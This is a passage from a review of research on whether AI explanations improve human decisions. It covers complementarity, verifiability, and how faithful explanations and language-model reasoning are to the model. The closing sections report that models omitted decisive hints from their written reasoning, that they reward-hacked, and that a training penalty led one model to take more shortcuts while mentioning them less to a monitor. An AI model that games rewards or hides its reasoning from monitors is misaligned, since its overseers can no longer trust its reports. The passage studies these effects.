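| Behavioural | Officers with the explanation, against officers with the same advice and no explanation | 73 − 70 = 3 |

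An officer who knew only the repayment rate would do best to approve everyone, and would be right 60 times. With the information in the applications, officers could make 80 correct decisions, and they already make 70. An explanation could therefore add at most 10 correct decisions, and this one adds 3.

Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor who uses chest X-rays and a model's risk score to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores 0.5. Using data from real patients, they estimate that an ideal reasoner would gain about 0.12 per decision from the patient's information, roughly a quarter of the score without it. For comparison, they used a set of rules to derive decisions from radiology reports. The human-complementary value is also about 0.12, so these decisions left most of the patient's information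 unused.

The 0.12 is the largest possible benefit. No doctors took part, so the study did not measure an actual one. The maximum depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation, even a useless one. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage because researchers can find out whether there is anything to gain before running an experiment. They also measured how much an ideal reasoner could learn from LIME, SHAP or similar past cases alone. All three provided far less information than the X-rays and other patient data, although similar cases provided more than LIME or SHAP. A doctor would have to use such explanations to read the X-ray better, not as a replacement for it.

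For Bansal and colleagues' reviews, the method shows that the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot with unaided people. In detecting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone do little better than chance, highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so people probably just followed a good model more often. A positive behavioural value therefore does not prove that an explanation improved people's understanding.

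The same reasoning applies to advice in general. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that, across four tasks, how much information a model's confidence added to people's own decisions predicted how much its advice improved those decisions.

### Explanations from newer language models

Most of these experiments used highlights, heat maps or short texts written by the researchers. Language models can now write an argument for each answer, and in one setting this changes an older result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten law school admission questions with advice from GPT-5, choosing the questions so that the model was right on six.

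| What students saw | Overall accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Advice and the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Advice and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Advice and GPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Bansal and colleagues wrote the expert explanations. GPT-5's explanations did much better, although in 2021 it was reasonable to treat the expert ones as the best that a machine might one day achieve. Students who read GPT-5's explanations scored above the model's 60%. They improved both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, so persuasion can't account for the whole effect. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 20 students per group and ten questions, and no group worked without AI help. The gain also did not carry over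 to visual puzzles. Students scored between 53.5% and 60.5% on these with every kind of AI help, and no type of explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone. This may be because an argument in words is easier to check against a question in words than against a pattern of shapes.

On other tasks the older results still hold. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict incomes and exam results with advice from GPT-4o, an older model. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. No style improved accuracy, even though participants learned the right answer after each case. People who read explanations followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations restated facts from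 a table that participants could already see, and arguments about parents' education or study time cannot prove that a particular student passed.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a language model to write explanations that improve people's decisions. Volunteers judged whether a short text came from a person or an AI. They received hints on what to look for, but no recommended answer. With hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, they were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Shu and colleagues used more than 21,000 of these decisions to train a program that predicts how people will respond to a given text and hint. They then trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 to write hints that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer.

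In a new experiment with 1,277 people, the trained hints raised accuracy to 63.8%, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text. Hints from a model trained on people's preferences between explanations did no better than the other baselines, none of which exceeded 55.2%. On a second task, guessing a US politician's party from a speech, accuracy was 61.7% with the trained hints and 50.7% without hints.

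This is good evidence that researchers can train for better decisions directly, and that training for explanations people like is a poor substitute. It is weaker evidence that people understood more, because the hints may have worked by revealing the model's prediction. For AI-written texts, 81% of the trained hints pointed to features people associate with AI, compared with under 40% of the other hints, and no group received a plain recommendation for comparison. A language model given the original hints in place of the volunteers was right 76.4% of the time, so people with the trained hints still did worse than a model would alone.

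The gap in accuracy between people and models may limit how much explanations help more than the quality of the explanations does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. The model got 68.9% of the questions right, while the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. A system that chose between the two answers based on confidence got 69.3% right.

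Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test set. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the questions the model answered correctly. On those it got wrong, the rise was only 5 points and could be due to chance, even though people also saw a second answer and an argument for it.

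## Verifiability: explanations that let a person check the answer

Heat maps helped workers in the Siemens factory inspect circuit boards, probably because a worker could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer, that is, check whether it is correct. Verifiability comes in degrees, since an explanation may save a person nearly all the work of checking or only some of it. Fok and Weld's argument concerns people who use a model's advice to decide individual cases. They accept that other explanations can still help a developer find faults in a model or an auditor inspect it.

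### Hard to solve, easy to check

Suppose someone has to say whether a large maze has a path through it, and an AI answers that it does. Without an explanation, the person can either trust the answer or solve the maze themselves, which would make the AI's advice pointless. If the AI also draws its path, they can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. There are 3²⁰ ways to colour a map of 20 regions, or about 3.5 billion, and finding one that works can take a long search. Checking a finished map takes one comparison for each shared border. Mazes are much easier for a computer, but a person still needs far longer to solve a large one than to follow a solution drawn through it.

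If the AI draws an unbroken path, that proves there is a way through the maze. A path that crosses a wall proves only that this route fails, and there may be another. If the AI answers that no path exists, it has nothing to draw, so the person has to search the maze to check.

A small change to the question can also make the same explanation much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person has to find the one with the shortest path. Fok and Weld expect that drawing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They have not tested this, and the person would still have to trust that each line is the shortest path to its exit.

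### A birthplace and a film review

Two explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let a person check the answer. Fok and Weld show this with two examples of highlighted text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a biography that says he was born there. A reader who trusts the biography can check the answer by reading only that sentence.

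In the second example, an AI is asked whether a film review is positive. It says yes and highlights the opening, where the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme. Further down, the reviewer complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. The highlighted words are favourable, so they make the wrong answer look right. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

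A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Sometimes the flaw is serious enough to be a useful warning, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But even then the doctor knows only that the model's reasoning is unsound, and has to make the diagnosis without the model's help.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from 25 papers. In five of these results, they judge that the explanations let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The tasks were trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could exchange messages with a language model. In the other 24 results, the explanations did not allow checking, and most were lists of important features or highlighted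 words. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in only three of these, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, and some of their decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they count written arguments about law school admission questions as uncheckable, yet in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who read GPT-5's arguments about such questions outscored the model. People may be able to check a clear argument but not a poor one on the same question.

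### What it costs to check

A person who could check an answer may still decide it isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, though not always consciously. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may accept the advice unchecked. If they are right, over-reliance should fall when checking becomes easier or a right answer becomes more valuable.

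They tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance and improved overall accuracy in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but it made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a path through it, so the highlight saves them little work.

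The next two experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check. Some participants read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of seeing it highlighted on the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

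The blue line shows that over-reliance can disappear when an error is obvious, but developers could rarely build such an explanation. The researchers knew where the path crossed a wall. A real system that could detect the crossing could reject its own answer and search for another one.

The fourth experiment varied the reward. For each large maze they solved, 114 people earned a bonus of 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, which would be sensible by a rough calculation. The AI is wrong 20% of the time, so a check that always leads to the right exit is worth 20% of the bonus on average, or 10 cents for the higher bonus and 0.2 cents for the lower. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking and 0.2 cents pays for about half a second.

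In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a suggestion alone for 100 credits and a suggestion with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower amount changed after each choice to find how much pay they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

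### How good a check has to be

Checking can make even a poor model useful. In the example of Avery and Blake, the AI was right about only 10% of images, but they could recognise every right answer, so Avery's accuracy rose from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

In 1,000 images, Avery gains 20 correct answers and Blake gains 50, because the AI gets those images right and they would have got them wrong. This assumes that the AI is right equally often on the images each person finds easy and hard. If the AI were right only about images that both people recognise anyway, it would save them some work but not improve their accuracy.

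Even a few mistakes in checking can erase the benefit of the AI's help. Suppose both people mistakenly accept 5% of the AI's wrong answers, or 45 of the 900. Avery now sorts only 855 images and gets 684 right, for a total of 784, which is worse than working alone. Avery does worse than working alone after accepting more than 25 wrong answers, and Blake does after accepting more than 100. The more skilled person needs a more reliable check because each wrong answer they accept is more likely to replace a right one of their own.

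### Sources and contradictions in language model answers

Language models often support an answer with facts and links to sources, which people could use to check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. One question was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw a language model's answer to each question, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the model's answer included an explanation (facts that supported it) and whether it included three links to sources.

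| What came with the model's answer | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers | People's overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument. But even with sources, people were right only slightly more often than if they had tossed a coin, on questions that Kim and colleagues had chosen because most people get them wrong.

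Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. People took about two minutes to answer when they clicked, instead of one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already doubted the answer.

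Some of the model's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, the model answered yes, but it gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Readers could have spotted the contradictions without opening any source, yet they still accepted most of these answers. The result comes from only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the others in other ways. This check, too, can only reveal errors, not confirm that an answer is right, because a consistent explanation can still be false.

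People seem more likely to read the evidence when it is placed next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, the fact-checking experiment that also measured trust, 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims. For each claim, they could click to open two documents that the AI had used, in the same window. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The comparison with Kim and colleagues is loose because the tasks differed. Here, participants had to judge the AI as part of the task, by deciding whether to use its verdict or do more research.

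Explanations partly replaced this reading. Of the people who saw only the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who also read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who also read an explanation of the uncertainty. Yet all three groups relied on the AI to a similar extent, accepting 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones overall. The experiment shows that people often accept wrong advice even when they can open the evidence with one click. It cannot show how much the documents reduced over-reliance, because everyone had access to them.

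In a trial run for the study, when the researchers asked only whether each claim was true, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI. People who have time to read good evidence may not need the model's answer, in which case the model is mainly useful for finding the evidence.

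Evidence in the question itself can be even quicker to check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked with 16 AI systems in tournaments. For one type of question, each team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have been right 78% of the time.

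Teams with a wrong first answer were 12% more likely to abandon it when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player preferred the second AI because it cited the question's text, and the team switched to its answer, which was correct. Players could check such citations against the question, but they had no way to check a confidence score.

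The 12% figure is a correlation, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. They did not assign explanations at random, and the AI systems that cited clues may also have been better or faced easier questions. Players also responded to superficial features. Quotation marks predicted well which explanation players would choose, but coherent reasoning better predicted whether the AI was right. Of the features the study examined, only the use of evidence was among the best predictors of both.

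### When the source is wrong

A person who checks an answer against a source still has to trust the source. In the Einstein example, the highlighted sentence convinces the reader only because the reader trusts the biography. If the biography were wrong, the reader would accept a false answer and believe they had verified it.

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the benefit they found may be smaller where sources are less reliable. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and ChatGPT invented references to medical papers. A reader can catch an invented reference by trying to open it, but a false claim on a real page is much harder to detect.

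*Show me the evidence* removed the names of sources from its documents so that participants' opinions of the sources would not affect the results, and told participants to consider all the documents reasonably reliable. Many participants complained about the missing names. Some looked for clues in the format and language, and especially in whether a document contained statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although nothing in the documents identified a source as respectable. False evidence can also contain numbers, so judging documents this way could easily mislead people.

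### Outcomes that nobody can check yet

Many decisions people make with AI advice depend on future events. A loan officer can check that an applicant's income is recorded correctly and that the model subtracted the right number of points for missed payments. Neither check shows whether the applicant will repay, since one applicant can repay while another with an identical record defaults.

Fok and Weld relate this to research on group problem-solving. On a maths problem, a group usually needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. On questions of judgement, there may be no way to demonstrate an answer, and the group can only agree on a decision. Fok and Weld class mazes and factual questions with the maths problems, and loan applications and predictions of reoffending with the questions of judgement.

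Even a demonstration works only if the audience knows enough to follow it. Nearly everybody knows that a path must not cross a wall, but to check a highlighted area in a prostate scan, a person needs to know where the prostate is and that dark tissue may be a tumour. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues more generally, with a theoretical proof, that explanations alone can improve people's understanding of how a model decides, but cannot show them where the model is wrong unless they also have some knowledge of the task to compare the model with.

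*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when this knowledge is weak. In its experiment, 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession an online biography described. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with advice from a model that was right on ten of them. For half of the cases, LIME showed the influence of each feature. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

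| | Income | Profession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature contributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants who felt sure of an answer would override the model. One rejected its prediction for a truck driver because they knew some drivers earn a good deal. Those who felt unsure checked the explanation for signs of error and, if they found none, tended to accept the advice. In eight cases in the income task, people who had been right alone followed wrong advice after seeing the feature contributions. In five of these cases, they said they had little intuition about the answer.

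The similar cases improved decisions without letting anybody check the answer, which is a problem for Fok and Weld's argument. One person's salary can't prove what another earns, but participants could see whether the model had been right about similar people. When the model's advice was wrong, participants still reached the right answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both similar cases, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. Errors on both similar cases were also a reliable warning in this sample, since the model was never right about a case after making them.

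Chen and colleagues call their numerical results exploratory, and with 26 participants the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, the similar cases revealed a pattern in when the model is right, which is what Jacovi and colleagues ask of an explanation. Similar cases can help with loans too, because a lender knows how its past loans turned out, even if nobody can yet check the current one.

### Whether the argument could be proved wrong

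Fok and Weld admit that their theory "may appear self-evident". If verifying an answer means finding out whether it is correct, people who have verified it will make better decisions. The theory could also fit any result, because one could always say that an explanation helped by making checking easier, or failed because checking was still too hard.

The argument is testable only if researchers can measure how easy an answer is to check without looking at the final decisions. For example, they could give people answers with and without explanations, time how long people take to judge whether each answer is correct, and count their mistakes. If the argument is right, these measurements should predict which explanations improve decisions in a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues' findings on similar cases suggest that the strict version, in which only checking helps, would fail this test.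 A weaker version could survive, in which checking is one good way to find out when a model is wrong, and a record of its errors in similar cases is another.

Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to a fair test because they set the difficulty of the mazes and explanations in advance. But mazes suit the theory unusually well because solving them takes no special knowledge, each has one right answer, and the researchers made sure that a broken path always meant a wrong suggestion.

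Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues started two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, in which the AI highlighted its answer in either one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They suggest that five paragraphs were still too easy to search, and in one of the studies at least 7 of the 17 people who had the longer text without highlights described skimming or searching it. They may well be right, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the results, so the idea that harder tasks make explanations more useful still needs a test on texts that people cannot skim.

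## Faithfulness: explanations that are true to the model

When a model refuses a loan, the loan officer has to take the explanation as an account of how the model reached its decision, and that account may be false. The officer cannot check the refusal itself in the way that a person can check a path drawn through a maze, even if the AI found the exit in some other way.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Both are different from the correctness of the answer. The rule about asthma, for example, faithfully described how the pneumonia model scored patients, but acting on it could have killed some of them.

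### Convincing and true are different things

Suppose a lending model counts missed payments but also, because of a quirk in its training data, takes off points for applications sent in the middle of the night. Dora and Emil both apply at 3 a.m., and the model refuses both. Dora has missed five payments and would have got a refusal at any hour. Emil has missed one, and the model would have approved him in the daytime. Each of them could receive either of two explanations:

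| Applicant | What decided the refusal | Explanation given | Faithful | Plausible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | Missed payments | Missed payments | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | The hour | The hour | Yes | No |
| Emil | The hour | Missed payments | No | Yes |
| Dora | Missed payments | The hour | No | No |

An officer who reads that Emil's application was refused because of the hour will probably find this absurd and ask the developers about it. People became suspicious of the newsgroup classifier in the same way, because the word "Posting" looked like a poor reason, and it was the one the model actually used. If Dora's explanation wrongly names the hour, the officer may overturn a sensible refusal. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful explanations can create this kind of misplaced distrust and lead people to question good advice. But an odd reason at least gives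 the officer cause to look at the decision again.

When the explanation cites Emil's missed payment, the officer has no reason to question the refusal, because the reason is legitimate and Emil's file confirms it. Each further refusal of this kind can add to the officer's trust in a model that bases its decisions on the time of application. That trust would stay the same if the model got worse but its explanations didn't change. Emil also loses out, because he may pay on time for a year, apply again at 3 a.m. and be refused again.

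The Eurovision experiment showed that plausible falsehoods do not always persuade people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which nonsensical or largely incorrect ones lowered it. These findings may conflict partly because they cover two kinds of bad explanation, those that are false but plausible and those that, like most nonsense, are also implausible.

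### Hiding race from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far a misleading explanation can raise trust. They studied US bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial, and had records of about 32,000 defendants. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list of facts to use.

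The researchers then built a model that the students ought to reject. It used race and gender but not jail terms or missed court dates, and its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test set. They built it from readable rules, so they knew exactly what it relied on. They also wrote three explanations of it, each a separate set of rules that imitates the model's outputs.

Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

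| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between those who read about race and those who did not is too large to attribute to chance. The gap appeared even though the researchers had told everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The paper calls the participants domain experts, but only 16 of the 47 students claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. A practising judge might have asked what else the model used.

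Letting students ask about the model helped in a small follow-up. Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it.

### Why a matching explanation can be false

The explanations that hid race agreed with the model on 97 or 98% of the defendants. Researchers often judge an explanation by this agreement, which they call fidelity. It measures whether the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, but not whether it produces them for the same reasons.

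Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still misrepresent the model. For example, two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, may always have the same value. If the model outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ is at least 0, an explanation based on whether *x*₁ is at least 0 will match the model's output in every case, yet it names a feature that the model never uses.

A lending model might have data on each applicant's ethnic group and district. If everybody in one district belongs to a minority and nobody elsewhere does, the rules "refuse the minority" and "refuse the district" produce identical decisions on past applications, so those applications cannot show which rule the model uses. Someone has to test the model on an application that the data do not contain, from a member of the minority who lives in another district.

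The same weakness can produce a false accusation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the scores of the court tool COMPAS, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS probably combines its factors in a way that a simple formula cannot copy, so the formula could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

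A faithful explanation shows whether a model uses race, but finding out whether black defendants fare worse requires comparing the outcomes for each group. The explanation that students trusted most did not mention race, yet it gave the same output as the model for 98.2% of defendants. A court that replaced the model with this explanation would therefore treat nearly all of them as before.

### Right advice with wrong reasons

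Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust, while Katelyn Morrison, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied decisions in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 136 people to identify birds with an AI's help and deliberately included some explanations that did not match the picture. For instance, the AI might name the right species but point to a yellow beak on a bird whose beak is black.

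According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. A birdwatcher who recognises the species can ignore a bad reason for a right answer, but a novice has little else to go on and may reject the answer too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) calls an explanation failed when the advice is correct but the explanation does not help the person, and distinguishes this from a misleading explanation.

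A follow-up used written explanations of architectural styles. Wrong explanations reduced the joint accuracy of person and AI. They also made people worse at the task when they later worked alone, apparently because people had learned the errors in the explanations.

These experiments bear on faithfulness only indirectly, because their explanations were false about the picture but not necessarily about the model. If an AI misclassified a beak as yellow and relied on that colour to identify the bird, an explanation that mentioned the yellow beak would be faithful but would still mislead a novice. Users need such an explanation to know when to doubt the AI, but to learn about birds they need explanations that are true of birds.

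### Whether to insist on a readable model

Rudin argues that false explanations are a reason to stop using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A readable model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ. A separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere, as Afroogh and colleagues also argue about surrogates. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. A lender that refuses 1,000 applicants could then give 100 of them false reasons without knowing which ones. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

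Rudin also objects that the arrangement gives developers two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong. Judges, too, need to know what the score leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for this themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers per defendant. If typists get 1% of them wrong, the chance of a form with no errors is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%. Rudin's three-rule model needs three answers, so about 97% of its forms would be free of errors.

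Reading a model can help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

Her proposed rule, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it, is that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, few if any black boxes would be likely to qualify. The burden of proof seems too heavy for images and language, since failing to find a good readable model does not prove that none exists. For tables of facts about borrowers or defendants, readable models often do about as well, so following the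 rule sacrifices much less accuracy.

A readable model guarantees an accurate explanation of how it works, but people may still use that explanation poorly. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's real weights were, if anything, worse at noticing its largest error.

### Whether a single decision needs it

Fok and Weld take nearly the opposite view. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to people who decide with an AI's advice, and care instead about whether those people can check the answer. An AI might produce "Ulm" as Einstein's birthplace from what it learned in training, and only afterwards search for a supporting sentence. The sentence would be a false account of how the AI arrived at "Ulm", but a reader could use it to check the answer just as well. They also cite studies in which people decided no better with readable models than with explanations added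 afterwards.

On Fok and Weld's theory, an explanation helps someone make a decision only if it lets them check the model's answer. Nobody can check a loan decision or a prediction of reoffending when it is made, so the theory implies that no explanation, faithful or not, will help an officer much with such a decision. Explanations remain useful for purposes beyond the single decision, such as debugging.

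A third view starts from those uses and holds that people need faithful explanations for work that spans many decisions. A developer whose explanations mention only missed payments will never find the penalty for night-time applications, and an auditor whose explanations mention only jail terms will pass the bail model. Users also need faithful explanations to learn when to trust a model. Suppose an officer concludes from 50 refusals that the model is too harsh on people who missed payments while in hospital, and starts to overrule it in such cases. That conclusion is sound if missed payments drove the refusals. If the time of application drove them, the officer has learned a pattern in the explanations that has nothing to do with the model's errors.

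This view seems right almost by definition for debugging and audit, but its claim about learning over time is less certain. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that earlier research does not establish whether people understand a model better as its explanations become gradually more correct. A user might learn as much from a rough explanation as from an exact one, provided the rough one omits nothing important.

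### The written reasoning of language models

Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, describes the written reasoning of language models as a loop. On each run, the model writes some intermediate reasoning in ordinary language, which becomes input to the next run, until it produces an answer. The text therefore helps produce the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. But the model also computes a great deal within each run, and it need not write all of it down.

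In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested how often models' written reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

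In another experiment, the Anthropic researchers trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Like the example of the application from outside the district, the test changes one thing in the input and checks how the output changes. It shows that written reasoning can leave out a decisive influence. It does not give a general rate of faithfulness, because a model can use a hint without any intermediate steps. When a problem is too hard to solve in one run, the model has to do more of the actual work in the text.

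### What happens when training penalises the text

Written reasoning can also become less faithful during training. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and some models learn to get the score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A penalty on any reasoning that discusses shortcuts might look like a remedy. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report what happened at Google when such a penalty reached a model's written reasoning by accident. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

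| Measure | Change over the training run |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in an initial period, and that this number then grew as fast as the signs of shortcuts did, to 1,260. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Much of the 61% drop therefore probably came from the model using fewer words about each shortcut. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled.

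In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grader, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The penalty selected for text that looked good to a grader, much as choosing explanations by users' preferences selects for text that looks good to users.

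A model's written reasoning may become less informative without any such mistake. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more within a single run, fewer problems require them to write out their reasoning.

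### Checking the account against the model's internals

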